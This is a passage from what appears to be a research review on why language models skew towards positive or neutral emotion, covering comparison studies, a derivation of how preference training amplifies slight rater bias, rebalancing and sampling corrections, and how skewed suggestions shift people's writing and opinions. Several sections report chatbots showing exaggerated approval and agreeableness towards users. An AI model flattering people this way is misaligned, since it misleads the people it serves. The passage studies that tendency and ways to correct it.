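| *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* | Replied to tweets | The tweets | VADER and LIWC | More positive |
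| Pyreddy and Zaman | Replied to tweets about AI | People's comments | Two clusters | More positive |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Revised essays | Drafts and students' revisions | NRC lexicon | Fuller of positive and negative words |
| *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* | Replied to or continued climate posts | The posts | Seven-label classifier | More neutral |
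| Warwick Business School | Rephrased tweets | The original tweets | VADER | More neutral |
| Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues | Played patients | Actors' answers | Seven-label classifier | More negative |

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Replies to tweets scored as positive with word counts and as neutral with the seven-label classifier. Both results can be correct for the same reply. "I'm sorry to hear that, and I hope things get better" contains "hope" and "better", which raise its score on a word list, but the classifier's only clearly positive label is joy, which doesn't fit the reply.

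The choice of comparison text matters at least as much. Replies to furious posts are usually calmer than the posts, whether a person or a model writes the replies, so it would be fairer to compare a model's replies with human replies to the same posts.

Whether models are more or less emotional than people also seems to depend on how emotional people are in that setting. The models were more emotional than human academics and the actors playing patients, who were mostly neutral, but calmer than people on social media, who were often emotional. A plausible explanation is that chatbots vary their tone less from one setting to another than people do, but this is tentative because the studies use different classifiers and models.

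The role in the prompt can override a model's general tone. Models asked to introduce themselves as disabled people wrote almost uniformly positive posts, while the simulated patients, who had a list of symptoms to discuss, were gloomier than the actors.

### Models without preference training

A *base model* is trained only to predict text. If base models already differ from people in the same way chatbots do, later training can't be the only cause of the difference.

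Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, tested six base models: four sizes of the first Llama, plus Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model received the headline and first three words of a New York Times article and wrote an opening paragraph. The 13,371 articles had appeared after the models' release, so none could have been in the training data. The seven-label classifier gave these results, with the lowest and highest shares among the six models:

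| Emotion | People | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.2% | 53.7–56.6% |
| Joy | 8.3% | 8.5–9.8% |
| Surprise | 2.9% | 2.7–3.5% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 8.8–9.7% |
| Anger | 8.0% | 6.1–7.7% |
| Disgust | 9.4% | 7.2–8.3% |
| Fear | 10.8% | 8.3–9.3% |

All six models wrote slightly more neutral and joyful text than the journalists. The four negative emotions together fell from 36.7% in the journalists' text to between 32.2% and 33.8% in the models' text, although sadness rose. These shifts are far smaller than GPT-4o's in academic writing, but the tasks and classifiers differ, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of preference training.

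Decoding could have contributed to the rise in the neutral share, because Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which favours common words. If temperature acted directly on the emotion labels, that setting would have raised the neutral share from 52% to 70%. The actual rise was less than five points, another sign that favouring common words is very different from favouring common emotions.

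The journalists also had more information than the models, because they had reported the stories, while the models generated them from headlines. The articles ran from October 2023 to January 2024, the first months of the war in Gaza, so some of the missing fear may reflect events that the models had no information about.

### The effect of the pretraining text

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) varied the training data directly. They trained nine small models from scratch, using three designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three collections of text. HC4 consists of medical and scientific writing, while SlimPajama and FineWeb are general collections, mostly from the web. They trained each model on 89 billion tokens, without any preference training.

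Maslenkova and colleagues had the models complete the BOLD openings about people of different genders and ethnic groups, then compared the sentiment of the completions with that of the original Wikipedia sentences. Models trained on FineWeb tended to be more positive than Wikipedia for every ethnic group. Those trained on HC4 were generally more neutral for ethnicity and showed no significant shift for gender. Because the models had the same designs and were trained on the same amount of text, the differences between collections must come largely from the text itself.

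Some existing skews persisted or grew, while others shrank. An unusually high share of Wikipedia's sentences about Asian Americans were positive (44.3%), and models trained on general text mostly kept or increased that share. An unusually high share of its sentences about Hispanic and Latino Americans were negative (12.6%), and most models reduced that share.

Maslenkova and colleagues describe the models as tending to amplify existing patterns, meaning the patterns in Wikipedia. But FineWeb's pages about actors and musicians may be more flattering than Wikipedia's. If so, a model trained on FineWeb would appear to amplify positivity even if it reproduced its training data faithfully. Ruling this out would require comparing each model's completions with sentences about similar people from its own training data.

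The experiment still shows that pretraining text can tilt a model towards positive or neutral language without human raters. It is weaker evidence of how large the tilt is in a modern chatbot, because the models had only 124 to 179 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while commercial systems have many billions.

Filtering the training data could produce a similar shift in emotion. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the removal of toxic pages from Llama's training data is the main reason for the lack of negative emotion in its output. But the filter would have had to be very broad, removing many fearful texts even though a fearful text, such as a report about a hurricane, need not be toxic. If the unfiltered data had the same mix of emotions as the newspaper and the model faithfully reproduced what was left, the filter would have had to remove about a fifth of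 all fearful texts to lower fear from 10.8% to the smallest Llama's 8.7%.

Removing some of the texts that express a rare emotion also barely raises the share of the most common one. If joy makes up 50% of a collection and anger 10%, a filter that discards 30% of the angry texts and 2% of the others raises joy only to 51.5%. Filtering can't explain differences between the four Llama models, which shared the same filtered sources. Fear's share was highest in the largest model, at 9.3%, and was between 8.6% and 8.7% in the other three.

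Relative to the filtered text that the model actually learned from, a skew caused by filtering wouldn't count as amplification anyway.

### How preference training changes the odds

Preference training often starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. Raters choose the better answer in each pair, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score, called its reward. The developers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it had before. In symbols, they look for the new probabilities $q$ that maximise

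$$\text{average reward} - \beta\,D(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $p$ stands for the old probabilities, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with natural logarithms, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

for an answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer whose reward is higher by one $\beta$ therefore has its odds multiplied by $e$, or about 2.72.

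In the metrics example, a faithful model writes 62% positive, 26% negative and 12% other texts. Suppose raters reward positive texts slightly more than the rest and are otherwise indifferent:

| Extra reward for positive texts | Positive to negative | Positive share of all texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 to 30 | 62% |
| Half of β | 80 to 20 | 73% |
| One β | 87 to 13 | 82% |
| Two β | 95 to 5 | 92% |

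With an advantage of one β, the positive share is 82%, the same as in the amplified output, even though the model started with the right probabilities and its developers may never have mentioned emotion.

Even a slight preference among raters for positive text can make nearly all of a model's output positive. Reward models usually treat the difference between two rewards as the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters choose the positive answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good, the difference is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Developers who use direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, often set β to 0.1. The difference is then twice β, and the optimal model produces 95 positive texts for every 5 negative ones.

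The calculation describes the end point of ideal training, and real training usually stops earlier. Rewards also depend on the prompt, since few raters would prefer a cheerful tone in a letter of condolence. But the calculation shows why a bias too small to notice in the ratings could be obvious in the chatbot's replies.

There is some evidence that preference ratings favor positive answers. Bian and colleagues used VADER to score the sentiment of the preferred and rejected answers in two public collections, PRISM and UltraFeedback. The preferred answers were significantly more positive in both, and the gap was wider in PRISM.

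Bian and colleagues attribute this gap to people's liking for answers that affirm them. That may hold for PRISM, where people rated the answers, but the ratings in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. The gap also doesn't show that raters preferred answers *because* they were positive. Raters may reject a refusal that begins "I'm sorry, I can't" because it is unhelpful, and VADER tends to score its words as negative. Helpful answers may also be longer, which raises the VADER score of a pleasant text. A better test would show raters two versions of an answer that differ only in tone. Bian and colleagues themselves call the link between training and positivity correlational.

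### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025), a paper on why chatbots give such similar answers, proposes a different bias in the ratings. People find familiar, fluent text easier to process and tend to like it better. The paper calls this *typicality bias*. In its model, the reward is the sum of an answer's real usefulness $u(y)$ and a bonus for being probable:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

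Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' liking for typical text. Substituting this into the solution above gives

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$. If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and the 62% share of positive texts again rises to 82%. Unlike a decoding setting, the change is built into the model's probabilities, so users can't easily undo it.

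The paper examines pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Answers to which base models assigned higher probability tended to receive higher ratings for helpfulness. This is evidence of a bias towards typical wording, which may not be a bias towards the most common emotion.

The two kinds of bias give nearly the same result when most texts are positive, but opposite results when most are negative. The table compares an extra reward of one β for positive text with a liking for typical text in which α equals β. It treats each kind of text as a single answer:

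| | Positive | Negative | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive data | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| After rewarding positive text | 81.6% | 12.6% | 5.8% |
| After rewarding typical text | 82.4% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Mostly negative data | 26% | 62% | 12% |
| After rewarding positive text | 48.9% | 42.9% | 8.3% |
| After rewarding typical text | 14.5% | 82.4% | 3.1% |

Only the reward for typical text always amplifies the majority emotion. A reward for positive text can instead turn a mostly negative mix into a mostly positive one.

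The paper's remedy is to ask the model for several responses with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. The most typical response to a request for one joke is the most common joke, but for a request for five it is a varied list, which should resemble the mix the model learned in pretraining. In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting.

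The paper measured variety in general, not emotion. If a chatbot avoids sad stories because they are less typical, asking for five stories about a dog should produce some sad ones. If it avoids them because raters rewarded cheerfulness, all five may well be cheerful. The same prompt could help distinguish the two explanations.

### Weighing the explanations

Typicality bias doesn't explain the academic texts well. Neutral was by far the most common label in the human versions, so a preference for typical text should have made the models' versions even more neutral. Instead, all four models expressed more approval, which a reward for positive tone explains better. The base models' news paragraphs did become more neutral, but those models had no preference training, so raters' preferences can't be the cause.

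The most suggestive comparison is between the two DeepSeek models in the simulated chats. DeepSeek developed both from the same pretrained base, yet the reasoning model was less positive. A difference in later training could explain this more easily than the pretraining text or its filtering could. The reasoning itself could also be the cause, since it changes the model's context when it writes.

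GPT-5 Mini's approval rate was about half of GPT-4o's. Mansfield and colleagues link this kind of change to OpenAI's attempt to reduce excessive positivity, after which some users complained that ChatGPT had become unfriendly. A chatbot's tone seems to be partly a product decision that can change with each release. But the two models also differ in size and pretraining, so preference training may not explain the whole drop.

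The simulated patients were less neutral and more fearful than the actors. Their prompts are a more likely cause than a preference for positive or typical text, neither of which would predict this difference. A chatbot trained to follow instructions may exaggerate the patient's role because the instructions consist mostly of symptoms.

Pretraining text probably gives models a small emotional tilt, and preference training is the best available explanation for the much stronger approval and agreeableness of many chatbots. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because none of these experiments measured the emotions in one model's output before and after preference training. Mansfield and colleagues report that preference training exaggerates the stylistic differences between models and people, but they give no matching figures for emotion.

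OLMo would allow a direct test, since its developers publish the training data and the model versions from before and after each training stage. Researchers could have every version continue the same openings, taken from texts outside the training data, at a temperature of 1 and compare the results with the original continuations. If the base model matched the human text and the share of positive continuations rose sharply after preference training, the raters' preferences would be the likely cause. Researchers could then use openings from mostly negative collections to test whether the training favours positive text or whatever is most common.

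## Correcting the skew in training data and in generation

Developers can correct an emotional skew by changing the training data, the training process or how a finished model produces text. The best-documented change to training data concerns captions for paintings.

### Paintings and their opposites

For *ArtEmis*, Achlioptas, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2021) showed each of 81,446 artworks to at least five people. Each person chose the emotion they felt most strongly from four positive emotions (amusement, awe, contentment and excitement), four negative ones (anger, disgust, fear and sadness) and "something else". They then wrote a caption explaining the choice by referring to details in the picture. Of the 439,121 captions, 61.9% had a positive label, 26.3% a negative one and 11.7% "something else". The metrics example uses these percentages, rounded, as its training shares.

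Many of the captions were so generic that they would have suited almost any picture. Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *It is Okay to Not Be Okay*, noticed this because a program that copied a caption from a similar-looking painting scored only 28% below a trained captioning model on METEOR. This metric measures how well a caption's words match human captions, allowing for synonyms. Copying can only work that well if similar paintings have similar captions.

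Mohamed and colleagues therefore collected a second set. They picked 52,933 artworks whose labels clearly leaned positive or negative. An annotator saw one of these alongside 24 similar pictures, chose the most similar one that evoked the opposite emotion, and explained the feeling. A viewer had originally praised one painting of fruit for its deep blue and purple colours. In the new caption, a viewer is disgusted by green mould on the fruit.

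The annotators gave 260,533 responses, nearly all of them new captions. Combining these with an equal number of the original captions lowered the positive share to 47% and raised the negative share to 45%. There were now 96 negative captions for every 100 positive ones, up from 42, although some individual emotions were still rare.

This near-even split reflects the procedure more than viewers' feelings. Most of the starting pictures had positive labels, so most tasks offered only negative emotions. Annotators could answer that none of the 24 pictures fitted, but did so only 3% of the time. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that most paintings can evoke contradictory emotions if people look closely. However, their instructions asked people who often answered that none fitted to stop participating, so annotators had a reason to find something unpleasant.

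### What the new captions improved

To test the new data, Mohamed and colleagues trained one captioning model on the original captions and another on a combined set of the same size. Both models received a picture and the emotion to express. The test used 703 paintings, each with at least 40 human captions that the original team had collected separately.

When scores were averaged per emotion, so that rare emotions counted as much as common ones, METEOR rose from 0.135 to 0.144. CIDEr, which compares short phrases and gives more weight to distinctive ones, rose from 0.091 to 0.111. The gains were largest for emotions that had been rare in the original captions. In a separate comparison on 100 paintings, 73% of people's responses favoured the model trained on the combined data.

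The CIDEr gain overstates the improvement, and the human preference is better evidence. Achlioptas and colleagues had warned that CIDEr is poorly suited to these captions because it rewards similarity to all the human captions of a picture, and people react to art very differently.

More data of the old kind would not have had the same effect. Mohamed and colleagues also trained a model on only 260,533 of the original captions, then compared it with models trained on about 455,000. These scores are averages over captions:

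| Training data | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| 260,533 original captions | 0.208 | 0.085 |
| All the original captions | 0.213 | 0.084 |
| Original and new captions combined | 0.218 | 0.094 |

On test captions from the original collection alone, CIDEr was slightly lower with the combined data (0.089) than with the original data (0.096), while METEOR barely differed. Mohamed and colleagues overlook this drop when they describe the combined data as better on every test set.

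It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from balance. Annotators were told to avoid phrases such as "nice colors", and comparing similar pictures made them look for details. More specific captions might have helped even if 62% of them had still been positive. The original collection contains about 115,000 negative captions, so researchers could isolate the effect of balance by combining these with 115,000 positive ones and comparing the balanced set with a random sample of the same size.

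The experiment doesn't show that amplification fell either. The researchers told the model which emotion to express, so the scores measure how well it wrote about each emotion, not how often it would have chosen that emotion.

### Reweighting existing data

Developers can also rebalance a collection without adding to it, by weighting some texts more heavily during training. Each text's weight is the target share of its emotion divided by that emotion's current share. To move from 62% positive, 26% negative and 12% other to 47%, 45% and 8%, the weights would be 0.76, 1.73 and 0.67.

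*A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) describes a gentler method for mixing datasets of different sizes, which uses a temperature to give small datasets more weight. The same method can be applied to emotion labels, using the same arithmetic as in decoding. A temperature of 2 would change label shares of 62%, 26% and 12% to 48%, 31% and 21%.

Reweighting is easy once the texts have labels, but it doesn't add new texts. If a collection contains only 50 texts about grief, a larger weight makes the model train on the same 50 more often, which encourages memorisation. Balanced data also doesn't guarantee balanced output. Arnold and colleagues trained a keyboard on equal numbers of reviews for each star rating, and it still favoured positive phrases.

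Reweighting also changes the baseline for measuring amplification. If the reweighted data is 47% positive and the model's output is 55% positive, the model has amplified the most common emotion in that data, even though its output is less positive than the original collection, which was 62% positive.

### Choosing the emotion before the words

Another approach is to draw an emotion label from the target distribution, then write text to match it. Achlioptas and colleagues built an early version that predicted the emotion a picture was most likely to evoke, instead of drawing one at random, and wrote a caption to match. On pictures whose annotators mostly agreed on the emotion, 52% of its captions matched the majority's choice, compared with 40% for a model given only the picture.

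Always choosing the most likely emotion label is greedy decoding applied to labels, so fear may never appear in a caption even if 40% of viewers feel it. Randomly sampling labels in proportion to how many viewers feel each emotion would preserve it, and the program's classifier already estimated those proportions.

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested label-first generation on sentiment. They asked four small Qwen and Llama models about the mood of people in 14 occupations and had them write stories about the same occupations. The target was one third each of positive, negative and neutral answers.

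Their method adds a special token for each label. One part of the training sets the probabilities of these tokens to the target shares, and another teaches the model to write text that fits the token. The results in the table are averages over the four models. The error is the average gap between a label's actual share and one third. An error of 44 points, the maximum, means that every answer had the same label.

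| Method | Error in short answers (points) | Error in stories (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28 | 35 |
| Stating the target in the prompt | 42 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced examples | 18 | 34 |
| Direct preference optimization | 34 | 34 |
| Choosing the label first | 14 | 22 |

Fine-tuning on balanced examples considerably reduced the skew in short answers but hardly reduced it in stories. Stating the target in the prompt increased the skew in short answers, and three of the four models then gave almost every answer the same label. A model generates each answer without access to the others, so an instruction about thirds provides little guidance for any single answer.

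Choosing the label first had the lowest average error on both tasks, but it raised the larger Llama model's error in short answers from 16 points without correction to 20. The error in stories remained large, though some of it may be misclassification, because another language model labeled the stories.

Label-first generation depends on the text matching its label. If $t_l$ is the chance of drawing label $l$, the share of texts that express emotion $e$ is

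$$q_e = \sum_l t_l\,P(e \mid l)$$

where $P(e \mid l)$ is how often a text written for label $l$ expresses $e$. Suppose a program draws "negative" 26% of the time, but 30% of the texts it writes for that label turn out neutral. Only 18% of the output will then be negative, unless other labels also produce negative texts. *SENSESHIFT* (2026), which edits text towards a chosen sentiment, had trouble with strongly negative targets, probably because its training data contained few examples of them. Label-first generation therefore still needs good training data for rare emotions.

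Jiang and colleagues' training had little effect on most general abilities, although a version of the larger Qwen model trained for gender scored 2.4 points lower on following instructions. Their method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most commercial developers keep private.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) draw labels using only a prompt that tells the model to write a random string and use it to calculate a choice. For example, the model could add up the numerical codes of the characters and keep the last two digits, with 00 to 61 meaning positive, 62 to 87 negative and 88 to 99 other. When five models chose between nine options with unequal probabilities, this method reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target by 70–96%. The options weren't emotions, but the method works the same way for emotion labels.

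Even more simply, an app developer can draw the label with an ordinary random number generator and put it in the prompt. Smart Reply's forced negative suggestion used the same idea with a fixed label instead of a random one.

### Rewarding a mix of answers

Preference training normally scores each answer separately, so the score can't reflect whether the model has already produced too many like it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, instead had a model write 64 answers to the same prompt and rewarded each according to how common its label was among the others:

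$$\text{reward} = 2\,(\text{target share} - \text{share among the other 63 answers})$$

Suppose the target is 62% positive, 26% negative and 12% other, and the group contains 52 positive, 10 negative and 2 other answers. Each negative answer gets a reward of 2 × (0.26 − 9/63) = 0.23, while each positive one gets 2 × (0.62 − 51/63) = −0.38. Training then makes negative answers more likely and positive ones less likely.

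Arabi and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model with mathematical distributions, such as the highest number in several dice rolls. The table covers 100 targets from five families that the model had not seen in training. The error is the total variation distance beyond what chance alone would produce.

| Method | Median error | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
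| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Rewarding underproduced answers | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The reward worked much better on opinion surveys and draws of coloured balls, where it removed 80–92% of the error on new prompts. That version of the training lowered the general knowledge score by 2.1 points. Survey answers resemble emotion labels more than dice rolls do, but they are still single choices, and Arabi and colleagues leave free text to future work.

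Supervised training needs more examples when the model learns from single answers drawn from the target probabilities rather than from the probabilities themselves. A rebalanced collection of emotional texts provides only single answers. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), training on single answers took about ten times as many updates as training on full probabilities.

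Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, combined a reward for correct answers with one for the mix of answers. Their model solved maths problems in five languages, which it used in roughly equal shares at the start. When they rewarded only correctness, the model shifted mostly to Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on another, although the reward didn't depend on language. Adding the reward for the mix kept the languages close to their target shares. Across the maths problems and a programming test, accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward alone.

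Part of this loss may be unavoidable, since a model that solves problems better in one language loses accuracy when it has to use others. Similarly, if people rate cheerful answers more highly, a model that writes sad ones more often will get lower ratings even if it writes them well.

How the reward is calculated matters for rare labels. If the target for a label is 12% and the model produces 3%, the difference is only 0.09, but the logarithm of the ratio, ln(12/3), is 1.39. A logarithmic reward therefore pushes the model much harder to produce the label. In Kulkarni and colleagues' maths and programming tests, the logarithmic reward usually came closest to the target, while the difference was often the worst.

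A reward of this kind can't restore a label that has disappeared completely, because the model never produces an answer with that label to reward. In some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs, a requested category fell to less than 2% of the output. A chatbot that never writes angry letters would need examples of them before the reward could work.

Training for diversity doesn't require a target mix of emotions. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects pairs of answers so that training favours good but unusual ones, and a setting controls the trade-off between diversity and quality. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this method and a similar one as having minimal effect on quality. But more variety doesn't necessarily improve the emotional mix, since ten stories about ten different animals can all be cheerful.

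Some models' output is already too varied. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuning a model on text its output should resemble can correct either too much variety or too little.

### Correcting the output of a finished model

Changing the temperature requires no training, but it removed only 19% of the error in Arabi and colleagues' test, even when the best temperature for each target was chosen with knowledge of the right answer. Temperature can't change which of two emotions is more likely, so if a model favours joy where the target favours sadness, no temperature will make sadness more likely than joy.

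A developer can also generate extra texts, classify them and discard some of those with the more common emotions. To restore the training shares from the amplified output in the metrics example (82% positive, 15% negative and 3% other), a program would keep all the "other" texts, 43% of the negative ones and 19% of the positive ones. The model would have to generate four texts for every one kept. Tan and colleagues also left their trained face generator unchanged, but they adjusted the random numbers it starts from instead of discarding images.

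### Choosing the target

All these methods except diversity training require someone to choose the right mix. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) defines bias as the distance from a desired distribution, which may be equal shares or real-world ones. These targets can differ widely. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, an uncorrected model made 8% of software developers women, compared with 21% in the US workforce. A model corrected to 21% would match the workforce but still be 29 points short of an equal share.

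For emotion there are more candidates, and they can disagree even about the direction of the correction. Suppose again that 82% of a model's texts are positive. The human shares and users' requests below are invented:

| Target | Positive share | Change needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 62% | −20 |
| Human text for the same task | 70% | −12 |
| Equal shares of three labels | 33% | −49 |
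| What users asked for | 90% | +8 |

Matching the share of each emotion in the training data removes amplification but keeps any skew that came from how people collected and filtered the data. The shares in text that people wrote for the same task are a better target for a program that simulates survey answers or predicts how viewers will react to a painting. Equal shares for all emotions are mainly useful for training a model to express every emotion well.

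The target mix of emotions has to depend on the request. Kulkarni and colleagues used the same target for every prompt, which is reasonable for the language of a maths solution. For emotion, a target of equal thirds for every prompt would make a third of all condolence letters cheerful. If a user asks for a sad story, every story generated should be sad.

The emotion shares in the original ArtEmis dataset are closer to how people spontaneously react to paintings, while the combined version provides more examples of unpleasant emotions for a model to learn from. A developer could use both by training on the combined captions and, when the user hasn't named an emotion, sampling one in the proportions that viewers originally reported.

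## Effects on people's writing and on later training data

When a keyboard or chatbot favours positive phrases, some of those phrases end up in what people write. People publish some of that writing, and developers collect it to train later models, which can then learn the same skew.

### Restaurant reviews with skewed suggestions

The keyboard that Arnold and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews suggested phrases that were more positive than those reviewers had written. Their second experiment tested whether such suggestions change people's writing. Each of the 38 participants listed two above-average and two below-average restaurant visits, gave each visit a star rating, and then reviewed all four on their own phone.

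The keyboard's suggestions were skewed towards positive phrases for two of the reviews and towards negative ones for the other two. The program started with the three most likely phrases and swapped in more positive (or more negative) ones, as long as each new phrase was at least 36% as likely as the one it replaced. The instructions stressed speed and called the suggestions "shortcuts", so that people wouldn't take them as advice on what to say.

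Crowd workers rated every sentence for positive content, from 0 (none) to 2 (clear), and separately for negative content. Positive content averaged 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones. This statistically significant gap was 77% as large as the estimated effect of giving the restaurant one more star. Negative content didn't differ significantly.

Arnold and colleagues conclude that positive suggestions turn mild praise into clear praise. But no participants wrote without suggestions, so the negative ones may have dampened praise instead. Even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average, scoring 0.07 in a sentiment program that rates text from −1 to 1. The positive ones scored 0.23, not significantly different from the unmodified keyboard's suggestions. In effect, the experiment compared ordinary suggestions with less positive ones, which may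 be why negative content didn't rise.

### Suggestions that contradict the writer

*How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?* (Bhat, Agashe and Joshi, 2021) reports a pilot study in which six people wrote film reviews with suggestions from versions of GPT-2 trained on positive reviews, negative reviews or both. Other people then read the reviews and guessed the writers' ratings. The guesses were within 0.7 points of the real ratings, which ranged from 2 to 10. With both positive and negative suggestions, some guesses were too high and others too low. A study of six reviews could have detected only a large effect. Most of the writers noticed the skew, and they often deleted phrases they had accepted.

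In a follow-up, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) asked 14 amateur writers to think aloud as they worked. The researchers compared each writer's rating of the film with the average rating of the reviews behind the suggestions, which was either 2.5 or 8.5 out of 10.

When the two ratings nearly matched, most writers didn't notice a bias, but the suggestions still influenced some of them. One writer, who had rated a film 8 and received positive suggestions, began with complaints about its slow pace, remarked "I'm being too much of a downer" and moved on to praise. Another gave a film 5, received negative suggestions and said afterwards that the review would have been more positive without them.

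Suggestions that flatly contradicted the writer mostly caused annoyance. One writer accepted the suggestion "made it all the more interesting" but changed "interesting" to "tiresome". Another started with a lukewarm opinion and grew so irritated by repeated suggestions of praise that the next sentence they wrote was plainly negative.

The think-aloud method shows that these reactions happen, but 14 people are too few to show how often. If the pattern is general, positive suggestions make favourable reviews warmer and leave most complaints unchanged. This effect would show up in the Wasserstein distance between sentiment scores but would barely change the share of positive reviews.

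### Suggested replies in conversation

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied Google's suggested replies in live chats. In their second experiment, 291 pairs of people discussed a policy issue. Both members of a pair were offered either Google's suggestions, a set of positive replies, a set of negative replies or no suggestions.

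Conversations with the negative replies scored lower on VADER than those with the positive replies or Google's. Google's replies had about the same effect as the positive set, but conversations with Google's replies did not differ significantly in positivity from those without them. When the researchers removed the suggested replies from the transcripts, the differences between the groups nearly disappeared. The suggestions had changed the tone because people sent them, and they had no clear effect on what people typed themselves.

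An earlier experiment with 219 pairs hints at a wider effect, in which people's own typed messages became more positive the more their partner used suggested replies. The researchers based this estimate on random assignment of access to suggestions, so that differences between people who like using them and people who don't wouldn't distort it. The statistical evidence was only moderately strong (p = 0.03).

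*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) provides some evidence from everyday use by comparing petitions from before and after a website added an AI writing tool. The later petitions were modestly more positive and less neutral, while the typical level of negative sentiment stayed the same. The comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a shift in what people petitioned about over the same period.

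### Opinions

Suggestions can also change what people think, according to an experiment that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiment concerned opinions on public issues, not emotion. It had two parts, with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first part, people wrote about standardized testing in schools, and some of them saw suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, those people ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested view than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

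The second part covered four other issues and measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

These suggestions contained arguments, so a cheerful phrase may not work the same way. Arnold and colleagues asked people to rate the restaurants again after writing. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after positive suggestions and by 0.10 after negative ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

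### What people gain from a warm tone, and what it costs

People often like the tone that models adopt. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by people with a background in psychology received an average empathy rating of 3.71, while replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. A review that the paper cites found the same preference for model replies in all 19 comparisons it covered.

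The models' replies also followed a template and varied less than human replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues divided the replies into ten tactics, such as giving advice or *validation* (telling people that their feelings make sense). A typical model reply restates the problem and validates the person's feelings, then offers advice and information, with some encouragement along the way. The full template matched 83–90% of the models' replies, and 60–83% of those from newer models in a second sample.

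The models favoured roughly the same tactics as the human writers but exaggerated their habits, using the common tactics almost every time and dropping some of the rarer ones. People restated the problem in 91% of their replies, and the models did so in between 97% and 100% of theirs. People shared a similar experience in 17% of replies, but the models never did, perhaps because developers don't want a chatbot to invent personal experiences.

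A formula that works helps someone who needs comfort once. Suggested replies also have social benefits. In Hohenstein and colleagues' first experiment, people felt closer to partners who used more of them and rated those partners as more cooperative. Arnold and colleagues' participants commented more favourably on the positive suggestions than on the negative ones.

Experiments have shown that skewed suggestions change how much praise a review contains, and that one-sided arguments shift opinions, at least for a short time, usually without people noticing. Suspicion may also be harmful, since people who thought their partner was using suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative. But this is only a correlation, and people were poor at guessing who was using suggested replies.

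Other harms remain conjecture. None of these experiments tested whether warmer reviews mislead diners or whether months of formulaic comfort leave people worse off. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports the worry that relentlessly cheerful prose could marginalize dissent. The web study it describes found more positive sentiment in AI text but did not test whether this affects dissent. The study also found no evidence that individual writing styles are disappearing, which is another common fear.

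### A loop through human judgement

People also label much of the data that models learn from, so a change in their judgement can end up in a model's training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested part of this loop with faces. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

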